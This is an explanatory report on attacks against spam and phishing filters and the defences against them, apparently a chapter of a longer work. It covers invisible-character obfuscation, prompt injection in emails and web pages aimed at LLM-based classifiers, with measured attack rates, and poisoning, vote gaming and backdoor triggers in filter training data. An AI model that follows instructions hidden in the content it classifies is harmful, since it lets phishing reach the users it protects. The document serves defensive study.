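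The most effective attacks also damaged the message most. An email whose key words have been replaced with "unknown" can't sell anything, and one with random letters in those words looks suspicious to the recipient. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to check whether an altered message is still spam. Synonyms keep the meaning, but they reduced the filters' performance by at most 3.5 percentage points, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym and stayed unchanged. This result therefore doesn't show that the filters would resist careful paraphrasing.

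The last column needs the most caution. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to write 500 spam messages and 500 ordinary ones, and five of the six filters did worse than chance on them. But the filters' training examples of wanted mail came from employees of Enron, which collapsed in 2001. The filters might have misclassified recent mail written by people just as often, and the study didn't test this. The result is therefore better evidence of the effect of old training data than of the effect of machine-written spam. Real mail services also use information about the sender, which none of the six filters did.

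### The invisible characters of 2026

A spammer's ideal change to a word would affect how the filter processes it but not how the recipient reads it. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a campaign that made such a change in millions of messages. Both authors work for Microsoft, and all the figures come from the company's mail-security product.

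The campaign used characters from a little-known part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol. These "tag" characters were meant to mark the language of a text but have largely fallen out of use, and most programs don't display them. In 2025, security researchers had drawn wide attention to them as a way to hide instructions to AI assistants, and Microsoft's team was searching email for such instructions. The team's first search kept returning the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. After the team excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as test messages from researchers.

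The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. For several weeks, the weekday count stayed between 1 million and a peak of 2.37 million on 26 February. The count fell almost to zero every weekend, as one would expect from scheduled bulk mailing. By late March, weekday volume had dropped by about 80%. Heavy use of the characters ended after 15 May, with some smaller bursts until mid-June.

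About 96% of the matches came from senders with finance-themed domain names, 148 of them on the first day. The messages offered business loans and lines of credit. Microsoft examined a sample and found that the senders had placed one invisible character inside words such as "funding". It found no hidden instructions.

A filter that searches for the exact word "funding" will no longer find it. The effect on a learned filter depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model works with. A common word like "funding" may be a single piece, which the model will have learned to associate with spam from thousands of loan advertisements. With a tag character in the middle, the tokenizer may instead produce three pieces: "fun", the tag character, which is very rare in the model's training mail, and "ding". The model has learned little or nothing about this sequence. In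 a filter that adds up weights, the +1 that "funding" contributed would disappear, and "fun" might even lower the score if it were more common in letters between friends. Changing four such words would be enough to take the loan advertisement from +4 to 0 without adding any good words or making a change the recipient would notice.

The senders also used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with many honest customers, so the mail came from servers with a good reputation and its links led first to the service's own tracking addresses. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives the same result for a message with or without the invisible characters. If so, the characters don't explain how the mail passed moderation, and the service would probably have sent much of it without them.

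According to Microsoft, protections that didn't depend on catching the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These include sender, domain and link reputation, checks for brand impersonation, and machine-learning classifiers. Splitting a word such as "funding" doesn't change the evidence about who sent the message or where its links lead. A domain that is a few days old and sends 20,000 loan offers in a day is still suspicious.

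The 99% figure comes from Microsoft, which sells the product, and doesn't measure how well the trick worked. Microsoft doesn't break the figure down by layer, so outsiders can't tell how often the text classifiers failed and another layer caught the message. The figure also doesn't apply to mail services with fewer layers. The match counts cover all messages that contained the characters, whether or not they were delivered or deceived anyone. Even a small remainder matters at this volume, because 1% of the peak day would be 23,700 messages.

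### How well the defences hold

Filters can counter invisible characters through *normalisation*, which means converting text to a standard form before the filter reads it. If the software deletes tag characters first, "funding" is whole again and the attack fails. This takes little computation and has almost no effect on legitimate mail, apart from three flag emoji. Because tag characters are so rare elsewhere, their presence can also count as evidence against the sender. But the list of characters to delete has to be complete, because spammers have long used other invisible characters in the same way. They have also long used letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, which the software has to replace rather than delete.

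Visible misspellings are harder, because the software has to guess which word the sender meant. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) added a spelling corrector and a program that separates words run together. They attacked several phishing detectors by altering letters, then cleaned up the emails that had evaded detection and tested them again. A logistic regression detector recognised 15.8% of these emails after ordinary cleaning and 94.2% after the extra steps. The rate for another type of detector, a support vector machine, fell from 85.1% to 77.5%.

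The correction also led to more legitimate mail being blocked. In a test with 22,458 legitimate emails, the precision and recall that Kulal and colleagues report for their neural network imply that it blocked about 800 with ordinary cleaning and about 1,240 with the extra steps, although it caught somewhat more phishing with them. The attacks were also not designed to evade the corrector. An attacker who adapted to it would look for misspellings that it leaves alone or changes to the wrong word, so 94.2% is probably too optimistic.

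A more general solution is to filter the text that the recipient sees. Microsoft's product can take a picture of the displayed message and extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR). Invisible characters don't appear in the picture, and neither do good words that a spammer has hidden by printing them in white on white. The filter therefore doesn't need a list of every trick that relies on a difference between the code and the display. However, OCR doesn't help against good words that the recipient can see, and it takes more computation than deleting a few characters. It is also a learned image model, which people can attack directly.

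Checks on the sender don't depend on the message's text. *Authentication* confirms that a message comes from a server approved by the domain's owner. This makes it harder to pose as a known bank, but a spammer can register his own domain and authenticate mail from it. Reputation systems partly address this by tracking the past behavior of domains and servers, but they are harder to use when spammers and honest senders share network addresses. About 92% of the 2026 campaign's mail came from one small block of addresses, but a provider that blocked them would also have lost newsletters from ActiveCampaign's honest customers.

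Adversarial training makes the text model itself more robust. Lowd and Meek's retraining was an early form of it, and Kulal and colleagues cite a study in which it raised a phishing classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of missed phishing and false alarms, from 86.2% to 91.7%. The gain is moderate, and a model trained on swapped letters may still fail on invisible characters. For tricks that normalisation can undo completely, adversarial training takes more work and gives a worse result. It makes more sense against paraphrases and good words, where there is no correct spelling to restore.

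Mail services combine these methods because each one checks something different. If three methods each missed 10% of spam and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.1% would get past all three. In practice the mistakes are related, since a sender can split his words and borrow a good reputation in the same message. He still has to evade several checks at once, and the combination keeps working when he changes one tactic. The security company Fortra documented this loan campaign before the senders adopted the invisible characters, about a year before Microsoft's report according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*. The campaign also continued after they dropped the characters. A filter that relied on the characters alone would have missed it before February and after May.

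## What changes when a language model judges the mail?

A filter that adds up word weights treats a command like any other text. If a spammer writes "mark this as safe", the filter adds the weights of those four words to the score. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so the same words might change how such a model judges the email.

Security companies accept this risk because a language model can judge what a sender wants. It may recognise a supplier's sudden change of bank details as odd without training on thousands of examples of that scam. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. According to IT Brew, 55% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the security company Mimecast used AI to detect threats, up from 46% a year earlier. The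 survey's figures for "AI" cover more than language models.

### One stream of text

To build such a filter, a developer writes instructions, for example to decide whether an email is phishing and answer with one of two labels. The software adds the email to the instructions and sends the combined text to the model, which uses all of it to compute the most likely next piece of text, the verdict. The email has to influence the verdict for the model to judge it, but a sentence in the email that resembles a correction to the instructions, or the conclusion of an earlier check, can also make the label "safe" more likely.

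Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which let attackers run database commands by typing them into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this doesn't work for language models. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give their instructions priority, but the underlying technology "inherently does not distinguish between" data and instructions. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's view that nobody may ever fully stop such attacks.

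### Hidden instructions and hidden filler

A sender can hide an instruction in an email, but this helps him only if the model follows it. He can also hide ordinary text, such as a shop's newsletter, which contains no instructions but makes the whole message look more like wanted mail. This is the good-word attack again, and it could have fooled a naive Bayes filter in 2004. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* calls the use of hidden text "hidden text salting" and reports that it is widespread in malicious email.

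Security companies often use the term prompt injection both for hiding commands in an email and for hiding harmless text in it. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, use it for a hidden newsletter. The difference matters for defence because a program that searches for commands will find none in a newsletter, and a model trained to ignore commands may still treat the newsletter as evidence that the email is legitimate.

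Filler may work less well on a language model than on a filter that adds up word scores, because the model can detect that a passage is unrelated to the rest of the message. In one case, Sublime's model classified a hidden story as irrelevant text meant to evade spam filters, so the filler counted against the sender.

### What senders have tried

In August 2025, Apostol's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* described a phishing email about an expiring password that may have contained instructions to automated analysis tools. A clearer case followed on 6 September, when someone sent a fake Booking.com invoice with a large block of hidden text. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the text told language models to classify the email as benign and supplied an assessment of it as a routine, low-risk invoice.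 It also included irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that first detect a message's language. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022 and downloaded a file containing more text aimed at language models.

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott described two emails whose hidden text was only filler. One was a fake cloud storage warning that hid the text of a real Adidas newsletter in size-zero letters. The other posed as a health insurance announcement and hid a passage from a romance novel in nearly the same colour as the background. Sublime flagged both, the first partly because of suspicious links and a sender who had never written before. The company seldom sees outright commands to a model, and puts them at "less than 1%" but doesn't say of what.

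In June, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a Sublime case that seemed closer to a real instruction. The email offered a shared document and linked to a page that stole passwords. Below a long blank space, it had a paragraph in small grey type that resembled data from Microsoft's Edge browser, followed by sentences in the voice of an AI assistant. Scholten and Filar think the sender wanted a security model to mistake these sentences for its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link.

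The paragraph could also have been included by accident. In *Copilot and metadata* (2026), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a user asks about a block of text with the same field names, and a moderator explains that Edge sends it to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, ahead of the user's prompt. The criminal may have drafted his email with Copilot and pasted in some of this text by mistake. The paragraph breaks off mid-sentence, which fits careless copying at least as well as a deliberate attack. Scholten and Filar don't discuss this possibility, and we can't tell from the message alone which explanation is right.

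StrongestLayer found the Booking.com email. Like Sublime, it sells email protection, so both companies gain when customers worry about such attacks. None of these reports identifies a scanner that the text fooled. SC Media writes that the attackers used prompt injection "to bypass" AI scanners, but describes only the attempt. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", when discussing the hidden filler, though he could imagine a situation in which it would. His remark is weak evidence that the technique fails, because a company mostly sees the messages its own product catches.

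### Experiments on phishing mail

Researchers can measure an attack's success directly because they know which messages are phishing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, December 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 with a framework called LLM-PEA. The researchers took 1,000 phishing emails, inserted one command meant to change the model's task, and counted how many emails each model then classified as safe.

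In a second test, the researchers started with 200 phishing emails that all three models had recognised. GPT-4o rewrote them in polished business language with the same meaning, which left 189 usable versions. The researchers tested these unaltered, then combined each one separately with six injected texts to make 1,134 messages. Some of the injected texts were orders, and others were claims that an administrator or a security system had already approved the email.

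| Phishing called safe | Original emails with a command (1,000) | Rewritten emails, nothing injected (189) | Rewritten emails with injected text (1,134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.3% | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Grok-3 | 12.3% | 0% | 1.6% |

Some of the emails behind Grok-3's 12.3%, apparently the most successful injection, might have fooled the model anyway. Without any injection, Grok-3 misjudged 12% of a balanced set of 2,000 phishing and legitimate emails. Hasan and colleagues don't report how many of these errors were missed phishing, so it's unclear how much the command added.

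The rewritten emails allow a better comparison. Among these, GPT-4o and Claude missed a smaller share of the phishing when the injected text was present, perhaps because a crude order to call a message safe is itself suspicious. Only Grok-3 did worse, missing 18 of 1,134 with the injected text and none without it. Polite rewriting was a far more effective attack on Claude than telling the model what to answer.

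Hasan and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed 10–40% of the time, but the highest success rate in their results is 12.7%. They also report that injection caused no false positives, but none were possible because the injection tests contained no legitimate mail. The study shows that a few fixed, blunt texts changed few verdicts on email. It doesn't show how well an attacker would do by adjusting the wording to each model's responses.

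### Experiments on phishing websites

A phishing email usually links to a website, and a separate detector may inspect that page. An attacker has more places to hide text in a page than in an email, because a page contains comments, descriptions and other code that visitors never see. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested four models on 2,000 fake login pages, made by placing 25 injected texts in eight positions on pages imitating ten well-known brands. Each model received the page's code, a screenshot and the web address. The addresses were random letters, which should have made the pages easy to recognise as fake, and every model did recognise them before the researchers injected any text.

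They tried a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt based on an earlier detector, and a defence called InjectDefuser. The defence puts the page's code between markers with unpredictable identifiers and tells the model to treat everything inside as evidence. It can also look up the brand's real web addresses, and it checks that the model's answer has the required format.

| Successful attacks on the 2,000 pages | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
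|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

With GPT-5, InjectDefuser reduced the number of successful attacks from about 800 to 5. Llama 4 still failed on most pages, so the defence depends heavily on the model. On 250 ordinary websites, GPT-5's false-positive rate fell from 1.6% with the minimal prompt to 1.2% with InjectDefuser, but Gemma's rose from 6.5% to 25.2%. Part of Gemma's improvement may therefore come from labelling more pages of every kind as phishing.

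The most effective texts were false explanations, such as a claim that the page belonged to a university's security training. With the minimal prompt, these succeeded in 58.3% of attempts against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Such a claim is harder to handle than a command because, if true, it would be relevant to the verdict. InjectDefuser instructs the model to disregard such claims.

These rates count every answer other than "phishing" as a success, including refusals and answers in the wrong format. That is reasonable if a service lets a page through when the model gives no usable answer. A service that holds such pages for another check would be safer than the table suggests.

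Koide and colleagues also added injected text to copies of 25 real phishing sites, making 225 test pages. On these pages, InjectDefuser reduced the success rate against GPT-5 from 52.0% to 8.9%, compared with 0.3% on the artificial pages. The real pages may be harder to judge, but this test also used a different mix of attacks, with only three of the original five techniques. With the minimal prompt, attacks on both sets of pages succeeded far more often than the attacks on email did. The two studies used different models, texts and definitions of success, so this gap doesn't show that websites are easier to disguise.

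The researchers also searched for real phishing sites that used prompt injection against detectors and found no clear example. The closest known case targeted an AI ad reviewer instead. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a scam page contained hidden instructions meant to get its advertisement past the reviewer.

### Defences

Deleting text that the recipient can't see defeats invisible characters, and it would also remove the Adidas newsletter and most concealed instructions. Some legitimate senders hide text too, to control the inbox preview, for example, so hidden text doesn't prove bad intent. It is still a useful warning sign, since Cisco Talos' *Newsletter computer console sing along* reports that it is far more common in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail.

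It is difficult to decide what a person can see. The grey paragraph in Sublime's June case was visible to anyone who scrolled far enough. Giving the model a picture of the page doesn't fully solve this. Koide and colleagues found that models with better vision were also better at reading faint text that people would probably overlook. Software also can't delete a web address that contains the injected words. When the researchers put text only in the address, 20% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5 with the minimal prompt, and none succeeded with InjectDefuser.

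A fixed output format gives the attacker less to manipulate. If the software accepts only "phishing" or "safe", injected text can't make the model produce a long or broken answer that the rest of the system mishandles. But the attacker usually wants the answer "safe", which the format allows.

An injected sentence is less likely to fool a filter that also uses signals from outside the text. Wescott recommends using the language model as one of several layers of detection, and Sublime's warnings about unknown senders and redirected links would apply whatever the hidden text contained. But a signal offers little protection if the attacker can easily control it.

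Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested eleven models on phishing emails without prompt injection. When told to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, the models caught 84.6% of typical phishing in his synthetic emails. They caught only 43.1% of 73 emails in which the two domains matched because the attacker had registered one domain for both, at about $10 a year. With a plain prompt that didn't mention domains, they caught 81.2% of the same 73, so the low rate came from the instruction, which made the models rely on a clue the attacker could supply. Litvak suggests giving models outside information instead, such as the age of a domain or lists of known threats.

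Litvak's test is a simple adaptive attack, because the emails satisfy the exact rule the models had been told to apply. Koide and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks on InjectDefuser, so its 0.3% with GPT-5 comes from texts that nobody had designed to defeat it. They have also published its code, which an attacker could use to practise against it. Hasan and colleagues tested attacks but no defence.

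The NCSC advises limiting the damage a successful prompt injection can do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. If a model only returns a verdict, the worst outcome is a wrong verdict. If it also opens links, an error can expose the user to malware, and if it writes summaries, it can pass on the attacker's words. IT Brew reported in July 2025 that invisible text in an email could make a summary feature display a false security alert.

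A mail service can go further and let the language model raise a message's risk score but never lower it. A hidden request for a "safe" verdict then can't get an email delivered if the other layers would block it. But this rule blocks more legitimate mail, because the model can no longer correct the other layers' false positives and adds its own. When Litvak told his eleven models to put security first, they missed only 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of legitimate messages on average. The rule also doesn't help with an email that only the language model would have caught, such as a request for payment from a supplier's hijacked account, with no link or attachment to check.

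## Can senders corrupt what a spam filter learns?

Spam filters go out of date quickly because spammers change their wording and new customers or projects bring new vocabulary into legitimate mail. Operators therefore retrain them, often on newly arrived mail, and strangers write much of that mail.

Outsiders can influence the labels too. Large providers get too much mail to sort by hand, so they rely partly on recipients who click "spam" or "not spam". Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) warns that spammers can abuse this feedback. A spammer who can only send mail can make wanted messages look like spam, and one who also controls some of the receiving accounts can make spam look wanted.

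### How a word becomes suspicious

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes poisoning attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with an "unsure" category. People had downloaded it more than 700,000 times, and BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin used nearly the same algorithm. The researchers assumed that the attacker could write any text but had little control over the headers, and that all his messages would enter the training data labelled as spam. Those labels are correct, so even a user who sorts his mail carefully trains the filter on the attacker's messages.

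SpamBayes gives every word w a score between 0 (typical of wanted mail) and 1 (typical of spam). If s(w) is the share of training spam that contains the word and h(w) is the share of wanted training mail that contains it, then

score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

In an invented example, the filter has learned from 5,000 wanted messages and 5,000 spam messages. A supplier's name appears in 20 of the wanted messages, or 0.4%, and in no spam, so its score is 0. An attacker then sends 50 messages containing the name, and the filter learns them as spam. These make up only 0.5% of the training data, but the name is now in 50 of 5,050 spam messages, or 0.99%, and its score rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.4), or about 0.71.

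The same 50 messages would hardly affect a common word. If a word appeared in 1,000 of the wanted messages and no spam, its score would rise only to 0.05. Poisoning therefore distorts the scores of rare words most, such as names and technical terms.

SpamBayes also smooths each score, so that a word it has seen only once or twice doesn't get an extreme value:

smoothed score = (k × x + n × score) / (k + n)

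Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is a neutral starting value, and k is the weight given to x. With x = 0.5 and k = 1, the score for the supplier's name rises from 0.02 to 0.71, so smoothing offers almost no protection.

SpamBayes judges a new message by up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It calculates how strongly these words point to spam (A) and to wanted mail (B), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The message's score is (1 + A − B) / 2. By default, SpamBayes labels a message spam if its score is above 0.9, wanted if it is at or below 0.15, and unsure otherwise. Strong evidence on both sides gives a score near 0.5, so a poisoned message can be labelled unsure even if many of its words still look innocent.

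### The dictionary attack

Adding another word to a hostile message doesn't weaken the effect of the words already there. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack. Its purpose is to make the filter block so much wanted mail that the user switches it off and sees the spammer's advertisements.

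The researchers used a public collection of 92,189 emails, including 39,399 wanted messages, drawn largely from Enron. They took 10,000 of the emails, half of them spam, and repeatedly trained SpamBayes on nine-tenths and tested it on the rest. For the hostile messages, they tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

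When 1% of the training messages were hostile, about 100 in all, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of wanted mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues use "misclassified" for wanted mail labelled either spam or unsure, so the 36% may include both.

The researchers later separated these outcomes in a test on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, so about ten hostile messages were enough to poison 1% of the training data. The last row simulates an attacker who could include every possible word.

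| Hostile messages contain | Wanted mail labelled wanted | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

Stern, Mason and Shepherd had found a similar effect in 2004 when they added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%, so a third of what the filter blocked was wanted mail. In another, it fell from 94% to 84%.

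The dictionary attack is less subtle than the 1% figure makes it seem. A message with 90,000 words is as long as a novel. In the larger experiment, 204 hostile messages with the Usenet list contained about 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail combined. A limit on message length would stop this version. The attacker could split the list across shorter messages, but if each contained a tenth of the words, he would need about ten times as many to have the same effect on each word.

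### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who wants to stop a particular message can send much shorter emails. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. He sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. He doesn't need to know the whole text of the bid, because when the filter learns from this spam, the scores of the words he included rise sharply, while the scores of words he failed to guess fall only slightly.

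The researchers tested this focused attack on 20 wanted messages, simulating an attacker who guessed some of the words in each. With 300 hostile messages and 30% of the words guessed, SpamBayes changed its label for 60% of the targets. With 100 hostile messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. It is unclear what share of the training mail the 300 messages made up, because the paper describes them as 16% of the original training mail, but they would be only 6% of the 5,000-message inbox it mentions.

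Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, reports a much stronger effect. With hostile messages at 2% of the mailbox and half the words known, his attack succeeded nearly every time. One possible reason for the gap is that Barreno matched the headers of the hostile messages to their contents. A header that describes the wrong format might prevent a filter from reading the text properly.

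Successful attacks often made the filter label the target "unsure". In the later test with 1% hostile messages and half the words guessed, 71% of targets became unsure and 23% became spam. Some mail programs leave unsure messages in the inbox, where the customer would still see the bid. Others move them to a separate folder.

*Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) applies the idea to online elections. The attacker poisons voters' spam filters to suppress mail from the voting system. Election staff would probably notice if someone took the voting website offline, but a voter who never sees an invitation may not vote. Official invitations also tend to follow a template, so their wording would be easy to guess.

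### Rejecting harmful messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message. It compares their errors on 50 other messages and repeats the test with five random samples. If the new message adds too many errors on average, RONI discards it.

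In the first test, RONI caught every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message made the small filter recognise, on average, at least 6.8 fewer of roughly 25 wanted messages. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced the number recognised by 4.4, so a simple threshold separated the two groups.

In the larger follow-up, RONI again caught every dictionary message but also threw out about 3% of ordinary mail. After this cleaning, the filter labelled 95% of wanted mail correctly, compared with 97% for a filter trained on all the ordinary mail. Training took about 100 times as long, though the researchers had not tried to make their program fast. RONI could also slow the filter's response to a new kind of spam, because genuine examples of it may appear harmful when the filter has not been trained on anything similar.

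Focused attacks are much harder to catch this way. A message full of one supplier's vocabulary mainly harms mail about that supplier, and the test messages may not include any. In the follow-up, RONI removed only 7% of the hostile messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when he had guessed them all. Even in the second case, the filter labelled only 21% of the target messages as wanted.

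On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. Barreno doubted that most users could do this, because they would not know which spam messages might damage a filter.

RONI also needs a sample of mostly clean mail for its tests. An operator who has a clean filter can compare new messages against it, but someone building a filter from old mail may not know whether the data already contains an attack. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) addresses both situations for naive Bayes filters and claims the first successful defence for filters built from mail that may already be poisoned. Its mixture model describes the training spam with several sets of word frequencies instead of one, so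 hostile messages can form their own group rather than distort the word frequencies for ordinary spam.

### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that leaves the hostile messages in the training data and adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and wanted mail, but if spam still scores higher, new thresholds might separate them.

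The software trains a filter on half of the data and uses it to score the other half. For each possible threshold, the software counts the spam messages that score below it and the wanted messages that score above it. It then sets the lower threshold where spam makes up 5% of these errors and the upper one where spam makes up 95%. The researchers also tried 10% and 90%.

With these thresholds, SpamBayes never labelled wanted mail as spam, however strong the attack, and labelled only a moderate amount of it unsure. But even with 1% hostile messages, it labelled almost all spam unsure. This defence would therefore leave the user to sort the spam himself, which is close to what a spammer using a dictionary attack wants.

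### False votes for spam

Poisoning can also help spam reach the inbox. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added an attack on SpamBayes that did this. At a webmail provider, spammers can also try to change the labels directly by voting "not spam" from accounts they control.

Suppose 10,000 people receive a message, and 300 mark it as spam while 10 mark it as "not spam" (the numbers are invented). About 97% of the votes are against it. If the spammer also sends it to 1,000 of his own accounts and marks it "not spam" in each, that share falls to about 23%. He needs far fewer accounts than there are recipients, because most recipients don't vote.

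Microsoft alleged a scheme of this kind in June 2010, when it sued a Connecticut man and several companies over spam sent to Hotmail users. According to Scarrow's *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (2010), Microsoft accused them of opening millions of Hotmail accounts and hiring people to mark spam as legitimate. The complaint alleged that they moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes, according to Online Media Daily's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*. An associate then cited these figures as proof that people wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it.

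These are only Microsoft's claims in a lawsuit, but the company had little reason to invent the embarrassing detail that the false votes had persuaded it. If the account is accurate, corrupted feedback can mislead the people who run a filter as well as its learning algorithm.

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and described spammers' false "not spam" votes as "vote gaming". The spammers used programs called bots to control many hijacked accounts. The bots sent spam from these accounts and also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in them. These votes let the spammers' servers keep sending for longer before the provider blocked them.

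A hijacked account is harder to spot than a new one because it has a real owner and a history of normal use. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore used clustering, which groups accounts with similar behaviour, to detect vote gaming. Their method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. They describe it as nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods for finding bots that send spam from hijacked accounts.

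The 1.1 million accounts show that the practice was widespread at that provider, but not how much extra spam reached people's inboxes. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.17%, a provider that checked 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. It would therefore be safer to ignore votes from suspicious accounts than to close the accounts.

Gmail faced similar attacks several years later. According to Bursztein, spammers made at least four large attempts to corrupt its filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He writes that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups try this, but he doesn't say whether any attempt changed what Gmail delivered.

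Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users or network addresses can contribute to the training data, for example by giving less weight to each further report from the same person. This works against a few accounts that report constantly. It is less effective against a million hijacked accounts that each report occasionally, so a provider also needs a method, such as clustering, that detects coordination.

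He also suggests running each new model alongside the old one on the same traffic, and testing it on a fixed set of normal messages and known attacks before release. These checks can reveal a large change before it affects users, and testing a whole model takes much less computation than testing every message with RONI. But like RONI, a fixed set is weak against focused attacks, because it can only reveal harm to the kinds of mail it contains. A slow attack might also go unnoticed when the new model is compared with the old one, if each round of training changed the filter only a little.

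### Backdoors

Vote gaming tries to make a filter accept a sender's mail in general, while a backdoor would make it accept only the spam that contains the attacker's trigger. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) takes the method that Gu and colleagues had used on images and applies it to email.

The experiment used SpamAssassin's public mail collection, which had 1,045 spam messages and 4,031 legitimate ones after empty entries were removed. The filter trained on 70% of these, and the researchers split the rest equally between validation and final testing. They tried two triggers, a humorous rhyme and a famous quotation, in five runs each. They poisoned copies of the training and test data but left the validation data clean, as it would be for a developer who doesn't suspect an attack.

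Sentences made of ordinary words would be poor triggers for a filter like SpamBayes, which scores each word separately. Those words already occur in plenty of other mail, so a few poisoned examples would hardly change their scores. Rare or invented words would work better, since the attacker could train the filter to associate them only with wanted mail. A neural filter that processes words together might learn to recognise a whole sentence, even if every word in it is common.

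The researchers could poison the training data directly. An outsider would have to get spam containing the trigger, labelled as wanted, into the provider's training data, perhaps through false votes. The experiment therefore tests whether a filter can learn a backdoor, but not whether a sender could plant one at a large provider.

### From small filters to large providers

The training set in the backdoor experiment contained about 3,550 messages, so an attacker would need to supply only 36 to control 1% of it. For a provider that trains on a billion messages, 1% would be ten million. A dictionary attack on that scale would hardly be practical, because each email would be as long as a novel.

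A large volume of mail gives less protection against focused attacks. When spam and wanted mail are about equally common and the hostile messages are few, the score of a word that doesn't otherwise appear in spam is roughly the fraction of messages containing it that are hostile. This estimate doesn't depend on the total amount of mail. If a company's name appeared in 2,000 wanted messages out of 500 million, 5,000 hostile messages containing it would raise its score to about 0.71, the same as in the example with 5,000 wanted messages.

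That calculation assumes a filter that learns word scores as SpamBayes does. Large providers also use other evidence, such as the sender's reputation, so a suspicious company name may not be enough to get a message blocked. Barreno expected his attacks to have only a small overall effect even on SpamAssassin, because word scores are just one of its components. The laboratory percentages are therefore a better guide to the risk for a small organisation that relies on a filter trained on its own mail than for a large provider.

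The other components can learn from corrupted data too. At the provider that Ramachandran and colleagues studied, the false votes helped spammers' network addresses stay in use. Microsoft's complaint describes a whole stream of mail that the company unblocked. An attacker who can influence a sender's reputation doesn't need to change any word's score.

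## How can the text to be translated make a translator go wrong?

An attacker may tamper with a text to make its translation garbled or incomplete, or to get a particular word into the translation, such as "approved" where the original means "refused". If the translator is a language model, the attacker may also want it to stop translating and do something else, such as answer a question in the text.

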